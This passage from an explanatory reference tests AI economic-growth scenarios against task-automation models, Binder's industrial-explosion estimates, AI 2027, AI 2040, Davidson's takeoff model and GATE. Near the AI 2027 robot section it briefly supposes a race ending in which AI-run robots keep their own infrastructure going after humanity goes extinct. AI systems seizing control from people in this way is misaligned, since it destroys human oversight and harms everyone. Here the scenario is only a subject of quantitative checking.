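*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, puts these mechanisms into a model of the US economy up to 2030. Jones also worked on two of the models above. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios, which are meant to show what different beliefs about AI would imply.

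The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and everyone else. Cognitive occupations employ 62% of workers, and AI can affect only the tasks in those occupations. Each task consists of many instances, such as each contract to be reviewed, and firms adopt AI one instance at a time. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, both between tasks and between AI and human versions of the same task.

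Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same position in mid-2026. Records of how people use Claude suggest that AI can affect 14% of labour tasks, weighted by pay. Census surveys suggest that firms use it for about 10% of the instances of those tasks, so AI does around 1.4% of all work. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
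| Labour tasks AI can affect, 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all labour tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
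| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first step from inputs to GDP is a multiplication. In the substantial scenario, labour earns 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of labour tasks, firms use it on 40% of their instances, and each one becomes cheaper by 0.45 in logarithms. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by about

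$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.032,$$

or 3%. GDP rises by more than that because automation makes capital more profitable and the economy acquires more of it. In the extreme scenario, extra capital matters more than productivity. Productivity is 13% higher than without AI, while 56% more capital, weighted by capital's average share of income, adds about another 24%. Unemployment takes some of this back.

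If AI does 30% of labour tasks, output can at most double under the formula. The model of Korinek and colleagues has the same limit if capital is unlimited and AI costs nothing. In their extreme scenario, output rises by only a third as much, because AI still costs money, capital is scarce and laid-off workers struggle to switch quickly between occupations such as software engineer and electrician.

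The extreme result depends most on the assumption about how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows 3% for every 1% rise in what owners can charge for its use. If it grows only 1%, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage ends up 9% below its path without AI instead of 10% above. With unlimited capital at a constant return, GDP rises 43%.

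### Where the extra capital comes from

The extreme scenario passes the task test, but the capital equation from the start of this reference is a harder check. Without AI, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP. If GDP in 2024 is 100, then without AI, GDP would reach 112.7 in 2030 and capital would be 394. The extreme scenario needs 56% more capital, or an extra 222, nearly all of it built after mid-2026. Over those three and a half years, GDP rises from about 107 to 149. Using the average of those two figures, the extra capital costs roughly half of GDP every year, on top of the quarter that already goes to ordinary investment.

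No large economy invests three-quarters of its output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They do so because much of the new capital would be compute, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build within a year or two. That is a reasonable defence for a single country like the United States, which can borrow from abroad, but it works less well for a scenario about the whole world. Even the version with scarce capital and a 21% gain needs extra investment of about 31% of GDP a year.

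A falling price of capital could also reduce the saving needed for 15% growth, because the same money would buy more computing power every year. The model has only one kind of capital good, which covers both chips and office buildings. A scenario that relies on capital getting cheaper should state the price it assumes, because the 15% growth rate depends on it.

### How close this comes to AI 2027

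Korinek and colleagues write that the extreme scenario is best compared with work on growth accelerations caused by human-level AI, citing AI 2027 as one example. The two scenarios are close at first. Their adoption formulas imply that AI does about 6% of all labour tasks in October 2027, compared with 8% in AI 2027 if remote jobs are a third of employment. Unemployment in AI 2027 has risen by about one percentage point by then, which also looks plausible, since it rises by 0.8 points in the substantial scenario when AI does 12% of tasks.

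After that, the two scenarios diverge. The extreme scenario does not reach 15% growth, half of Davidson's threshold, until 2030, while AI 2027 has "stratospheric" growth in 2028. The model could not reproduce such growth because Korinek and colleagues left out rapid advances in robotics, which is also largely why they stop at 2030. The productivity of physical work does not change in the model, so even complete automation of cognitive work would leave 38% of labour tasks to people.

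The model also can't produce a singularity. A bigger economy spends more on research, but the resulting ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Ideas are also hard to find, and their benefits take decades to build up. In the extreme scenario, extra research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. Modellers have to include anything AI contributes to its own improvement in the productivity gains they choose. The model can therefore test whether a given amount of automation is enough for a given growth rate, but not whether AI could improve that quickly. Korinek and colleagues treat the research effect as a lower bound.

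Economists who commented on an early draft disagreed about whether it overstated or understated AI's effects. According to Anthropic, some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a "thought experiment". Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in data, and more than one economist argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

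A survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026 produced answers close to the substantial scenario. The median result across respondents was GDP 8.6% higher by 2030. The answers give a sense of what the public expects, but they aren't evidence of what AI will do. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

### The case against double-digit growth

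In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep exploding, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. Imas is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Both think 4% or 5% is a more reasonable baseline. The predictions they dispute include growth of 10% to 15% a year, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and economic doublings in the 2030s, from Sholto Douglas, a researcher there.

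The check should start with levels of GDP, because people are bad at judging growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. The ceiling formula gives the minimum share of tasks that must be automated to reach a given level. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling GDP requires automating at least 29% of tasks, and a tenfold increase requires at least 68%. If ordinary progress continues at 2% a year over the 15 years, these shares fall to 18% and 63%.

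Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit rates. A textbook model produces an explosion once capital can replace labour, because extra machines no longer run short of people to operate them. They argue that such a model depends on five assumptions, all of which have to hold in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
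3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyberattacks that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The task model is most useful for the second assumption. Suppose tasks that take up half of all spending become 100 times cheaper than the other half. At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy ten times as much of them relative to the rest, so their share of spending falls from 50% to 9%. Further improvement in those tasks then applies to only 9% of the economy. The same has happened in farming. The economist Ben Jones, who also reviewed Davidson's report, gave farming as an example of a sector that people have already automated to an amazing degree.

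The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows 15% a year, and nearly all of that growth comes from automation and investment rather than new ideas. Moll and Imas point out that the model reaches double-digit growth only in that scenario, but it does so without a research explosion in the rest of the economy. The AI itself would still have to improve very fast. Anthropic expects this to require AI systems that improve themselves, so a weaker form of the assumption is still needed.

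The task model is little help in checking the third and fourth assumptions. Korinek and colleagues leave out falls in demand, financial crises and catastrophes, so a scenario can pass their model's test and still fail because of any of these.

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper with the extreme scenario, has reached a position similar to Moll and Imas's. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in which he accepts that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. This is consistent with the working paper, which does not assign the extreme scenario a probability.

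Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which he and others agreed in August. His side loses if US real GDP per person grows at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession isn't enough. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, so people on the fast-growth side may still think they will probably lose. The extreme scenario would win them the bet, because its 15.4% logarithmic rate is equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%, or about 16% per person.

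Current data can't settle the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and they attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. But if AI does only 1.4% of all work, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, all three of their scenarios predict a small effect in 2026. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

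### Replies from those who expect faster growth

One reply is that growth has accelerated this much before, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Tamay Besiroglu makes this argument in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth. These precedents are weak evidence about timing, because the earlier accelerations took far longer than 15 years and an economy at the frontier cannot grow by catching up.

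Another reply is that people may matter less to the future economy than Moll and Imas assume. In *What remains scarce after AGI?*, an interview with Imas recorded before the exchange over double-digit growth, Patel describes a machine economy that builds factories and does research without people. Imas expects scarcity to remain in a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. Patel doubts that this sector could be a large part of such an economy.

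The ceiling on output depends on the share of tasks for which people insist on a human. If that share is 10% and the elasticity is 0.5, output can still grow a hundredfold, more than enough for a decade of 30% annual growth. Human tasks would have to make up at least 27% of the original list to rule out that decade, or 49% to rule out 15 years of 10% annual growth. Ballet and bartending alone make up far less than that. Care, teaching and medicine might make up enough, if people refuse to accept machines for most of that work. The reply also assumes that machines can reproduce themselves, since otherwise factories will run short of people long before consumers do.

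Economists who build feedback into their models tend to find faster growth. Potlogea and Ho report that growth surges more easily than expected in GATE, a model that links investment in AI to automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find explosive growth in their model of connected research sectors. Korinek worked on both that model and the extreme scenario, which has 15% growth, so the gap comes from what each model includes. Korinek and colleagues also give this explanation, naming the feedback missing from the scenario.

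### How GDP counts things that become nearly free

Moll and Imas accept that GDP may miss some of the benefits of AI, which could seem to explain away low growth. How much it misses depends on how a good becomes cheap. Suppose people buy one legal letter and one haircut, each for 100 dollars. AI then cuts the price of a letter to 1 dollar, and people buy ten letters but still one haircut, as they would at an elasticity of 0.5. Output rises 5.5-fold when measured at the old prices, from 200 dollars to 1,100, but only 9% at the new prices, from 101 dollars to 110.

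American statisticians deal with this by regularly updating the prices and chaining the results together. If the price of letters falls gradually, the chained measure shows growth of 82%, even though spending on letters drops from 100 dollars to 10. So GDP records most of the benefit while the price is falling. Further gains add little because letters have become a small part of spending. Even unlimited letters would only double output if nobody moves to cutting hair. The bottleneck in this example would remain even with perfect statistics.

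The chain can't track things that are free from the beginning, because they never have a price. Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* gives the example of free calls over Messenger and WhatsApp. A few hundred engineers provide them to about 4 billion people, and by its account the statistics count the engineers' hours but no output, so productivity appears to fall. Consumers get the benefit without paying for it. The post suggests that, for free services, this unpaid value could be 10 or even 25 times what GDP records, but those multiples are guesses, and it doesn't measure how much of AI's value GDP misses in this way.

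Free services that GDP statistics leave out can't support a scenario's claim that GDP grows 30% a year. An author who wants to count them has to change the claim, for example to "living standards rise 30% a year." That may be true while measured GDP grows 5%, but a tester would then need some measure of living standards.

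## Checking growth driven by machines that build machines

Output has a ceiling in the task model because people still do some of the work, and the economy can't produce more people the way it produces equipment. If machines can do all the work, the economy can use its output to add machine workers as well as equipment. Growth then depends on how fast the whole set of machines can copy itself.

Dividing the capital equation from the start of this reference by $K$ gives a simple rule:

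$$g = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

Growth is the savings rate times output per unit of capital ($Y/K$), minus depreciation. The same rule holds for capital today, but $Y/K$ falls as machines accumulate. In the textbook formula with exponents of one third for capital and two thirds for labour, eight times as many machines with the same workforce produce only twice as much, so output per machine falls to a quarter of what it was. Once capital can replace labour everywhere, eight times as much capital also supplies eight times as much labour, so output rises eightfold, $Y/K$ stays constant, and growth doesn't slow.

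Growth driven by machines that build machines isn't necessarily fast. If capital is worth three years of output, people reinvest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by $0.25/3 - 0.05 = 3.3\%$ a year. Reinvesting 60% raises this to 15%. If capital is also worth only one year of output, growth reaches 55%. (These are continuous rates, so 55% compounds to 73% over a full year.) A scenario with full automation therefore still needs assumptions about how much people reinvest and how productive the machines are.

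Economists broadly accept the mechanism. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. In a model by the economist Restrepo, output eventually becomes linear in compute and labour, so growth follows the expansion of compute even if people keep some inessential work.

### The fastest growth an economy can sustain

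A single figure for capital combines equipment that can't do the same job, such as power stations and lathes. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow when it has to produce everything it uses.

Suppose a factory needs one machine as equipment and half a unit of power to make one machine a year. Producing one unit of power a year takes a plant built from two machines, and a tenth of all equipment wears out annually. An economy that makes 100 machines a year needs 50 units of power, so it has 100 machines in factories and 100 in power plants. Its 100 new machines equal 50% of the 200 it already has, and after replacing the worn-out tenth, it grows 40% a year. Leaving out the power plants would give a growth rate of 90%.

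The general version replaces the two products with a list of industries:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

Here $x$ is the output of each industry. Per unit of output, $A$ gives the goods that industries use up, $D$ the replacements for worn-out capital and $B$ the capital they need. Solving for the largest $g$ that keeps every output positive gives the maximum growth rate and the only mix of industries that can sustain it. Nobody consumes anything in this calculation, so a real economy with the same technology would grow more slowly.

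### An estimate from American industry

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at Coefficient Giving, applies this model to the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The latest full set covers 2017. Binder adds data on each industry's equipment and buildings. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same.

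| Assumptions | Continuous growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and compute at their expected cost, plants run as now | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Robots and compute at their expected cost, emergency pace | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency pace, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Plants run all week, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.95 | 9 months |
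| Emergency pace, delays and costlier mining, with people consuming part of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

These rates are far above the simple rule's maximum for today's economy. If capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, reinvesting all output gives growth of only 28% a year. But much of today's capital is in houses, shops and hospitals. An economy built for growth would concentrate on machinery, metals and construction, where a dollar of capital produces more.

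The result depends heavily on full automation and cheap machine labour. Binder prices a robot at 30,000 dollars, which it would earn back in six weeks by working around the clock in place of labour that costs 30 dollars an hour. For mental work, he relies on a rough estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain, which implies that one 425,000-dollar server could do the work of more than a hundred people. Plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If the work took a hundred times as much compute as he assumes, a server would replace about one worker, and machine labour would no longer be cheap.

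In Binder's detailed calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time at today's working hours from 15 months to just over two years, though he writes that even such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Growth at that rate is still explosive by Davidson's definition, but it is too slow for a scenario in which output doubles every year.

### Getting from today's economy to that one

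The maximum rate applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Binder's simplest account of the transition starts with investors putting a share $i$ of GDP each year into a small, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate $g$. If the old economy stays the same size and capital is worth $k$ years of output, total output doubles after

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{i}\right)$$

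years. About 13% of American GDP now goes into physical capital. If all of it went into the new sector, with $g = 0.6$ and $k = 3$, doubling would take 4.5 years. With only 0.1% of GDP it would take 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 therefore less than triples the wait, because the sector soon supplies most of its own capital and comes to dominate the economy however small it was at first.

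A fuller version with 71 industries keeps people's consumption from falling and lets a planner choose where to invest. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity supply takes about four years to double and another two to double again, so Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Saving more than about 70% of output barely helps, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

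*The industrial explosion*, an earlier essay, tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots would take around a year to double in number with current physical technology. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, so both estimates require robot numbers to grow much faster than they have recently.

### Who buys it, and what it is made of

One objection is that nobody would want so many goods. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new kinds of goods. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, which would take less than four years if output doubled every year. After that, growth requires new wants or owners who keep reinvesting. Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of their output because those that don't will fall behind. This gives a reason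 they might reinvest but doesn't show that they will, and Moll and Imas list the same issue among the conditions for an explosion.

Raw materials are less of an obstacle at first. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. As ore grades fall, mining copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times today's size, but aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. Binder's estimates for metals only go up to tenfold growth, and some scenarios go far beyond that.

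If people still have to do one task in 20, Binder estimates that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the Amdahl limit from earlier, and it assumes that all workers move to the tasks that still need people.

He also warns that his rates describe physical output, not GDP, which matters for any scenario that gives a GDP figure. As long as every industry grows at the same rate, prices don't affect how fast the total grows. But GDP also includes services that people still provide, and as those take up more of spending, GDP grows more slowly than factory output.

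### AI 2040's two-hundredfold decade

The AI Futures Project published its second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, on 9 July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China agree in the scenario to a "verified slowdown" of the race to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced the scenario, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and says the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

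The evidence for its boldest economic figure is a comment under that announcement. A reader quotes footnote 99, in which the economic model has world GDP growing "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s, and points out that this can't be right. Two hundred orders of magnitude would be a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The quoted note also says that the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold while the population hardly grows, so the intended figure is almost certainly 200-fold growth over the decade, which is 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months.

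It also has to fit the scenario's other growth figures. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives GDP growth of about 85% by 2032–33 and describes an agreement that caps growth at one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. The cap also settles the ambiguity noted earlier, since it shows that the economy, not its growth rate, doubles every year. If output grows 3% in 2030 and 2031, 85% in each of the next two years and 100% in each of the remaining six, it ends the decade 232 times as large. If the 85% growth starts in 2033 instead, with 3% in 2032, output ends the decade only 129 times as large. The figures are consistent if growth rises sharply by 2032 and then stays close to the cap.

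Binder's transition is slower. If machines could do everything on the first day of 2030, and world output took four years to double and then grew at the cap, it would grow by a factor of $2^7 = 128$ by the end of the decade. To grow by a factor of 200, output would have to double for the first time within about three years and four months. An author could defend that by assuming better technology than in 2017, or factories that companies had built for automation before the decade began.

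The quoted footnote gives the model's result but not its savings rate or capital productivity, so a tester has to work backwards from the simple rule. The table shows the most capital could be worth if each growth claim were true, assuming 5% depreciation. Capital today is worth about 36 months of output.

| Claim | 25% of output reinvested | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040, average for the 2030s: 70% a year | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
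| AI 2040, 2032–33: 85% a year | 5 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| AI 2040's cap, and AI 2027's robot economy: 100% a year | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| AI 2027's appendix: 200% a year | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |

By Binder's estimates, 70% growth would require people to reinvest about 56% of output if plants ran all week, or 90% at the emergency pace. Both are far above today's savings rates. They are possible when people are getting richer every year, but AI 2040 also promises to give much of the output away.

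Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the scenario's government pays every American adult a dividend from fees for compute and robot permits. The dividend starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The description of a Buying Into the Singularity podcast episode with two of the authors also gives the last two figures and says the payments are annual.

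The dividend rises 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, but the economy can grow only eightfold in three years under the cap. The dividend's share of output must therefore nearly triple, unless the figures include inflation. American GDP is now about $120,000 per adult. If it doubles by 2032 and then every year after that, it reaches $1.9 million per adult in 2035, and the dividend is about half of that.

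If people spent the whole dividend, at most half of output would be left to reinvest. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which is too slow for the growth in AI 2040. The scenario works only if recipients save much of their dividend or machines are considerably more productive than those in the 2017 data. The second assumption is reasonable because the scenario's AI systems have years to invent such machines, but the claim of 200-fold growth then depends on a rate of invention that can't be checked with the simple rule.

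The footnote says GDP would have grown even more without severe limits on AI progress and robot production. But those limits can't be so severe that robots become scarce, because new factories would then stand idle for lack of workers and output per unit of capital would fall, as it does with a human workforce. The robot fleet has to double about every 16 months on average, unless each robot's output also rises.

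The scenario also has to fit the supply of materials. If iron use grew in step with GDP, the decade would consume about 940 billion tonnes of ore, while geologists have identified somewhat more than 800 billion. The world could mine lower-grade rock, but an economy 200 times as large would more plausibly use much less metal per dollar of output.

### AI 2027's robots

AI 2027's robot economy doubles in about a year without outside trade. That is within Binder's range if the robots reinvest nearly everything they produce. In the race ending, they soon have no people to support, so they could do this. The appendix has output tripling every year, which is faster than any rate in Binder's estimates and so requires better technology, which a superintelligence might supply.

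The early production figures are easier to defend. A million robots a month at 30,000 dollars each would cost 360 billion dollars a year, less than companies now spend on AI chips and datacentres. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to robots much as factories switched to military goods in wartime, with a robot economy appearing within months. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so making 12 million robots wouldn't need most of that capacity. It would still be a fast start, because the race ending reaches this rate by the end of 2028, while Epoch AI considered 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged.

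Even so, robots can't explain the "stratospheric" GDP growth of 2028. If production rises steadily from almost nothing to a million a month over the year, about 6 million robots will exist by the end of it. If each works around the clock and replaces four people, they do the work of 24 million people, or 0.7% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Even if production doubled every year after that, the robots wouldn't match the human workforce until about 2034. Such growth in 2028 would therefore have to come from cognitive work or from AI systems directing human workers, and the task model limits how much either can add.

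Fewer robots than that would be needed for the scenario in which humanity goes extinct in 2030. By the middle of that year there would be about 38 million robots, able to do the work of 150 million people. They would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep the AI systems going, but not the schools, shops and hospitals where many people now work.

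## Running the whole scenario through one simulation

Each check so far has used some of the scenario's own values as inputs. The compute check took as given what the company in AI 2027 spends, the research check how many chips it uses, and the growth checks how much of the world's work AI does. A scenario can pass every check separately and still fail as a whole, because a value that lets it pass one check may make it fail another when both use that value.

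A scenario might have companies spend 20% of world output on compute, other investment take 40% so that factories can keep up, and people consume 50% because they are getting richer, all in the same year. Each figure might seem plausible on its own, but they add up to 110%. AI 2040's dividend was inconsistent with its growth rate in much the same way.

Clashes in timing are harder to spot. If AI does a third of all work in 2029, companies probably trained it in 2028 on chips they paid for in 2027. The growth it brings comes too late to pay for those chips, so somebody had to lend the money or consume less two years earlier. Hidden parameters can also clash. An author might assume easy substitution between tasks to get fast growth from partial automation, and hard substitution to explain why people still earn high wages, but the same tasks can't have both elasticities.

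An integrated simulation prevents these clashes because every quantity has one value per year. The modeller starts with a year's chips, algorithms, machines and workers, which determine how many tasks AI can do and how much the economy produces. People then divide that output among consumption, chips, research and other investment, which sets the starting point for the next year.

### The Full Takeoff Model

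Davidson built a model of this kind in 2023, two years after his report on explosive growth. Epoch AI coded the model, ran its simulations and put a version online where readers can change the settings, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson counts takeoff as beginning when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and ending when it could do the same for every one of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year, and if there were enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

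The model repeats five steps:

1. Companies train their largest AI system. The effective compute they use determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do.
2. AI joins people and capital in producing goods and services, in hardware research and in software research. Each has its own production function, in which the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest.
3. Investors put part of the output into chips, training and research. Once they wake up to AI's economic potential, this spending grows faster.
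4. Research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient, although ideas get harder to find.
5. Companies use the better chips and algorithms for a larger training run, and the cycle starts again.

According to the mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model takes the paths of general technology and workforce size as inputs.

Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task would take $10^{36}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. He thinks training it to do 20% of tasks would take 10,000 times less, or $10^{32}$. If the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, $10^{34}$ operations are enough for 60%.

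When Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with parameters drawn from Davidson's ranges, the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years and the median date for full cognitive ability was 2045. Both figures assume that such AI arrives before 2100. Davidson's own median estimate of takeoff length, which also draws on arguments outside the model, is about three years.

| Takeoff shorter than | Davidson's estimate | If full ability takes only about $10^{31}$ operations | Counting only tasks in AI research |
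|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

The last column has slower takeoffs because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it can do more than 20% of AI research, and progress is already fast.

All of these figures describe what AI could do. If people keep control of AI, Davidson expects its use to spread more slowly, with about ten years between AI doing 20% of economic tasks and more than 95%. A scenario that moves from capable AI to a transformed economy within months therefore needs an explanation for fast adoption as well as fast research.

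### What the three years depend on

Effective compute that grows 10,000-fold in 3.6 years is growing about 13-fold a year, or tenfold every eleven months. At that pace, takeoff would last eleven months if the two thresholds were a factor of ten apart, and eight years if the factor were a billion. Davidson's range includes both gaps. His evidence for that range is indirect, such as the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and people, and how unevenly AI performs on different tests.

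Feedback from AI to research also makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter in the simulations, so a 3.6-year takeoff would take nine years without it. Effective compute would then grow less than threefold a year, slower than it has recently. Dean has the leading company's chips growing 3.4-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled annually. If training runs kept pace with the chips, effective compute would grow tenfold a year and cross the gap in four years with no help from AI. A three-year takeoff in a story is therefore poor evidence that its author assumed strong research feedback.

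Two settings can remove most of the acceleration. One makes extra researchers get in each other's way, and the other makes it hard for AI labour to replace the remaining inputs to research, such as compute for experiments.

The model also links the length of takeoff to its date. If the compute needed for full ability stays the same, a shorter takeoff means that partly capable AI arrives later and has less time to speed up research. Davidson found that shortening takeoff by two years delays its end by about three years. A writer who wants both an early date and a short takeoff has to assume that full ability needs less compute.

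The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Many are educated guesses, so a modeller who dislikes the resulting date can find a reason to revise one of them. Epoch AI calls its ranking of the parameters a superficial sensitivity analysis.

Some critics reject the single scale of effective compute. Researchers at MIRI expect that a new kind of AI could be far more capable for the same compute. If so, the distance between two points on Davidson's scale would be of little use for predicting takeoff. Davidson put the probability of a large jump near the human level at about 6%.

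The model also lacks robots that build robots. Davidson notes that with capital and technology held fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, the same as the maximum gain from automating half of all tasks at an elasticity of 0.5. His model is therefore better for testing a scenario's claims about research than its claims about factories.

The predicted years are outdated, because Davidson guessed that the surge in investment would begin around 2034, and spending on AI chips and datacentres is already approaching 1% of world output. The estimate of the time between the two thresholds may still be useful, since it depends less on when the surge began.

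### How GATE works

Davidson set rules for how fast investment could grow, whereas in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment depends on what it will earn. The model, described in *GATE* (2025), a technical paper by a team at Epoch AI, has three modules, which cover compute, automation and the wider economy.

The compute module follows the equation

$$\dot{C} = C\,\frac{\dot{S}}{S} - \delta_Q C + I_q H S$$

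where $C$ is effective compute and $\dot{C}$ its change over time, $S$ is the efficiency of software, $H$ is how much computing power a dollar buys, and $I_q$ is spending on new chips at their normal price. About 30% of the chips, $\delta_Q$, wear out or become obsolete each year. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware improves only the new ones.

Buying chips quickly costs extra, because factories take around two years to build and suppliers of specialised equipment can't expand at once. Let $x$ be a year's purchases divided by the existing stock. The cost of each unit, relative to its normal price, is

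$$\frac{(1 + a x)^{\chi} - 1}{\chi a x}$$

where $a$ and $\chi$ determine how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of $\chi$ above 2. With $a = 1$ and $\chi = 3$, purchases equal to the whole existing stock cost 2.3 times the normal price per unit, and purchases of three times the stock cost seven times the normal price. These adjustment costs stop a story from turning a sudden flood of money into an equal flood of chips.

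In the automation module, the share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting level $f_0$ until training compute $C_T$ reaches a threshold. From there it rises to 1 according to

$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\left(1 - \frac{\log_{10}(T/C_T)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $T$ is the compute needed for full automation and $\Delta$ is the distance from the threshold to $T$ in factors of ten. If $\Delta$ is 4 and training is still a factor of ten short of $T$, AI can do 75% of the tasks it couldn't do at the start. Letting a model think for longer also helps. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much compute to run a model extends its abilities as far as a tenfold larger training run would.

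Chips not used for training run "digital workers", which do automated tasks alongside people. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. The economy module combines human and digital labour with capital and a fixed factor such as land. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. The simulation holds general technology constant, so AI affects output only through extra labour and the investment that follows.

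An imaginary planner decides, for all years at once, how much output people consume and how much goes to chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides compute between training and digital workers. Total spending each year can't exceed that year's output, and compute use can't exceed the compute available. Within those limits, the planner maximises the value of present and future consumption.

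By default, this planner foresees the future perfectly. Unlike real investors, who have to guess, it knows how much compute full automation will take and how much that automation will be worth, so spending heavily can be worthwhile years before AI produces much.

### What the default runs produce

The launch post for Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports simulations in which investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent rate of 3% a year. Even with modest returns to research, the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

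Three months later, Potlogea and Ho published a closer reading. Under the simulation's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% growth requires AI that can do roughly 50% to 70% of them. Simulated growth reaches 23% as early as 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output.

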